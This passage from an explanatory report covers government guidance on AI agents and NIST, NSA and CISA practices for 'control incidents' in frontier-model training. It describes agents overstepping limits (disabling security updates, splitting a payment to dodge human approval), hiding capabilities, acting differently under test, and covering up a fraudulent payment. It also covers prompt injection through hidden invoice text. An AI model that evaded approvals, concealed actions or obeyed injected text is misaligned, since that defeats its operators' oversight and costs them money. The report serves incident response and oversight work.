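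Most of the agencies' advice since 2020 had concerned outsiders who attack AI systems. Behaviour risk also includes harm that an agent causes when nobody is attacking it. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that must keep a system running turns off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies add that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do, and that agents may behave differently during a test. The building firm should therefore be wary of relying on a successful trial, though a trial that the agent fails is still useful.

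An agent can also run up costs as it works. The agencies warn of attacks that keep an agent busy until it exhausts its computing resources, and separate guidance for organisations in October 2026 covered AI usage costs.

### What the building firm could let the agent do

Paying invoices is not a low-risk task, because a bank transfer is difficult to reverse and anyone can send the firm an invoice. If the firm followed the agencies' advice, it would not let an agent pay bills on its own. It could still have the agent read each invoice, match it with an order and prepare a payment for someone in the accounts office to approve. The agent would need to see invoices and orders, but not to release money or change a supplier's bank details.

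The agencies insist that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise an agent that misunderstood an invoice could also decide that the invoice was too routine for anyone to check.

If the firm receives 300 invoices a week and checking each takes two minutes, someone spends ten hours a week on approvals, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save. That person may also stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of correct payments. The agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can undo them. The firm could then require approval only when the sum is large, the supplier is new or the bank details have changed.

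The agencies also recommend giving an agent more independence in stages and reducing that independence after failures. After several good months, the firm might let the agent pay small bills from long-standing suppliers, up to a daily limit. It is debatable whether this is still a low-risk task, but the daily limit would cap the firm's loss. Without that limit, a fraudster who learned the approval threshold could send many small invoices instead of one large one.

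### What vendors and customers should each do

ASD's ACSC and the other agencies distinguish developers, who build agents; vendors, who sell them; and operators, who run them. One company may both build and sell an agent. The building firm is an operator.

The advice on design is mainly for developers, and the advice on development is for developers and vendors. They should give each agent its own identity so the firm can tell which agent did what. They should build in ways for people to interrupt an agent or approve its actions, keep records by default, test the agent before release, and check components from other companies. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person.

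The advice on deploying and running agents applies to both operators and vendors. For the building firm, this means limiting the agent's permissions, expanding its role gradually, monitoring it, and deciding in advance who is responsible for its errors. Customers can also use the design advice when choosing a product. The firm might ask a vendor whether the product would let the firm require approval for every change of bank details and see why the agent made a particular payment.

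The shared advice leaves a gap when the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, because the vendor and the customer could each assume that the other is watching it. Britain's 2025 code of practice assigned such duties more clearly. Participants raised the same problem at a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, which more than 400 people attended. They wanted contracts to state more clearly what vendors are responsible for and when they must notify customers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The customer has the most influence over these terms before it buys the agent.

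The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them. A building firm with one IT employee can't follow them all, but it can limit what its agent is allowed to do, which the agencies stress throughout. That measure alone might have saved PocketOS's backups by denying the agent permission to delete them.

The agencies also want organisations to treat agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity, much as CISA argued about AI in general in 2023. They concede that rules written for human staff don't always suit agents. David Soto, head of security at the cybersecurity company Trellix, told IT Brew that governments should adapt existing rules to explain what they mean for agents, and called the US government's current efforts "barely starting".

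### Unauthorised actions during training and evaluation

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, some of which affected outside organisations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosed cases and estimates that about half reached an outside party. The writer's own count, which includes other documented cases, is over 80.

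The real number could be much higher. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar incidents may have happened over the summer. These are guesses, and outsiders have no good way to check them because developers have mostly decided for themselves what to look for and what to disclose.

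The existing advice did not fit these cases well. The May guidance is mainly about agents that organisations deploy, and the joint guidelines of 2023 are mainly about securing AI products against attackers. The voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 takes place shortly before a model goes to outside users, when the developer may already have been running it internally for months.

The agencies' first document aimed at training and evaluation inside the companies that build frontier models came out on 16 October. NIST, the NSA and CISA called it *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). CISA said it was particularly for unreleased, "cutting edge" agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers often switch off some of a model's protections to find out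 what it can do, so a model can be more dangerous during testing than after its release.

CAISSI, NIST's testing centre, wrote the practices with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre. CAISSI had been marginal to the June order, but it contributed its experience of testing frontier models, and members of an industry and research consortium gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

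### Control incidents and near-misses

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be stated or implicit, but they must be meant to set the limits of the task or keep people in control. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it.

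A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. An agent could cause one by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority. The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to.

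A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

To see how the definitions work, suppose a developer is testing a new model on office tasks. The model can use a real bank account with a small balance, and a person must approve every payment above $1,000.

**The split payment.** The agent has to pay an $1,800 invoice and makes two $900 payments without asking for approval, although nobody suggested this. Each payment complies with the wording of the approval rule, but together they defeat its purpose. The definition covers implicit policies, so this looks like a control incident if the action is "significant". The sum is small, but a model that avoids human approval unprompted could do the same for thousands of customers. The developer has to decide how serious that is, and the agencies list severity scores as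 a subject for future work.

The agent prepares the same two payments on a public holiday, when the bank isn't processing transfers. An engineer notices and cancels them the next morning. This is probably a near-miss, because only luck prevented the payments. A strict reader could argue that it was a control incident, because the agent had already got around the approval rule by splitting the bill. Either label would be useful to the developer, as long as somebody records the event.

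If a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay $900 into a different account, and the agent obeys, the agencies do not count this as a control incident. They treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. They treat a model with a deliberately planted hidden trigger the same way.

There are good reasons for this exclusion. The split payment shows what the model does unprompted, which its developer may need to correct in training. The hostile invoice shows that the model is easily tricked, a weakness of language models that the agencies have known about for years and already address by recommending limits on what a model can do. Counting the two together would make it harder to see whether models were becoming more likely to exceed their instructions. The hostile invoice may still count as an ordinary cybersecurity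 incident, so existing procedures can apply to it.

The drawback is that whoever discovers the missing money doesn't yet know which kind of case it is, and has to stop the payments and save the records before finding out. Agents in training also read a great deal of text from strangers, and a developer that found something hostile in it might be tempted to blame the attacker. Some cases would be mixed. If the agent obeyed the fraudster's invoice and then altered the accounts to hide the payment without being told to, the attacker would have directed the payment but not the cover-up. The agencies' wording leaves room to treat the cover-up as a control incident, since they exclude only cases where hostile instructions are the "primary cause".

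### Leadership sign-off and outside auditors

The ten practices follow five stages, based on NIST's existing advice for ordinary cyber incidents.

| Stage | What the agencies ask of a developer, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can do, and make sure staff are ready for an incident |
| Detect | Look for unexpected activity, and check that the means of detecting it work |
| Respond | Keep the evidence, and stop the activity |
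| Recover | Confirm that the agents are under control before they resume work |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Companies should assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a release, and start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that one assessment can cover several runs, and that a company should record its decision to restart after an incident and the risk it has accepted. Such a record would make it harder for executives to claim later that engineers had never told them about a problem.

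But the same executives are under pressure to release the next model, and the agencies don't define how much risk is acceptable. Partly for this reason, the agencies also ask developers to work with independent outside auditors who assess their controls and their ability to detect incidents. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September had already promised outside audits.

The agencies ask for an independent auditor but leave the choice to the company, which could pick one that depends on the company's goodwill for access to future models. Critics cited by Johnson argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. Johnson does not settle the dispute. A conventional security firm knows how to investigate a break-in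 and preserve evidence, while a group like METR has more experience of how advanced models behave. An audit of a control incident would need both kinds of knowledge.

Auditors may also have to examine AI systems that supervise other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models during tests, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test a company's controls before the company relies on them.

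### Who should be told what

The agencies want developers to share information at every stage of an incident, and what they share depends on the recipient.

| Recipient | What the developer should share |
|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target | Notice that this happened, then timelines and transcripts for the people responding to it |
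| Other companies involved, such as those that ran the test or supplied the computers | Lessons from the incident |
| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever the law on cybersecurity incidents requires |
| CAISSI and the NSA | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses, explaining what the agent did without authority and why |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

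The voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA could be the most useful to the government because they would describe events that existing law mostly does not cover, such as an agent that evaded an approval rule and harmed nobody. Sending them is risky for a company because the 2015 information-sharing law may not protect a report of an event that had no attacker.

Lawyers may also limit what a company shares. A National Law Review article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the findings confidential in court. It also notes that preserving evidence can conflict with privacy rules and a company's usual schedule for deleting data. These precautions make sense for a company that expects a lawsuit, but a developer that followed them closely might tell the government much less about what went wrong.

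### Can voluntary practices work?

Developers face no consequences for ignoring the practices. The companies disclosed the summer's incidents without any such guidance, which shows that some of them are willing to be open. Those disclosures give no reason to expect openness from a company that has kept quiet, or from one that disclosed a minor incident and withheld a serious one.

National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI reasonably, even though the agencies state that they are not giving legal advice. Insurers might ask about control incidents in questionnaires, customers might put the definition in contracts, and lawyers might ask for a company's records of near-misses. This is plausible, since Britain's voluntary code has already become a European standard that buyers can cite. But the change would take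 years, and it could discourage companies from recording near-misses that their opponents might later read in court.

Congress could move faster. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require big suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would not cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon, and it might not count an agent evading an approval rule as a security incident.

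### Victims and customers

The Mitiga co-founder's main complaint in TechRadar is that the agencies wrote for the few companies that train advanced agents, while the incidents harmed organisations that were not running the agents. The agencies say the practices "may also apply to deployers", meaning organisations that use such agents, but the advice is hard for a company to follow if it can't see inside the model and doesn't control how its vendor trains it.

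The complaint is fair about customers but only partly fair about victims. The agencies ask developers to notify affected organisations, share evidence with them and set up a way to receive reports from outsiders, but they don't tell victims what to do. A victim can follow ordinary advice on computer intrusions, because to the victim the event is an intrusion, but that advice won't explain why the intruder behaved as it did.

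Late notice makes this worse because many organisations delete their activity records after 90 days. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. A victim that learns of a breach after four months may have no records left to investigate, and may have to rely on the developer's account.

The article suggests that companies write notification duties into their contracts with every vendor of agents. The building firm could do that with the vendor of its invoice agent. Such contract terms would not help an organisation that had never dealt with the developer whose agent broke into its systems, as was true of many of the summer's victims. Those organisations would need a law requiring developers to notify them, or at least developers that promptly follow the voluntary advice.

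### What the agencies plan next

The July 2025 AI Action Plan asked NIST to help build AI into the government's established incident response methods. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded participants in the May workshop of this request. NIST has since published its report on the workshop, with a list of planned work.

The main item is an update to SP 800-61, NIST's standard advice on responding to cyber incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The invoice with hidden instructions would probably belong in Part A and the split payment in Part B. Customers like the building firm need to know how to respond to both, so the update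 could help them if it makes clear what to do before anyone knows the cause.

NIST also plans to form a community of people who handle AI incidents, and a group on monitoring and containment for companies that develop or test highly capable agents. Other projects will examine what records AI systems should keep and how organisations should share evidence. Workshop participants pointed out that the prompts and outputs an investigator needs may contain sensitive information, as the patients' letters at the hospital would.

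ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of work on the Key Practices may also address agents. NIST has set no deadlines for its planned publications.
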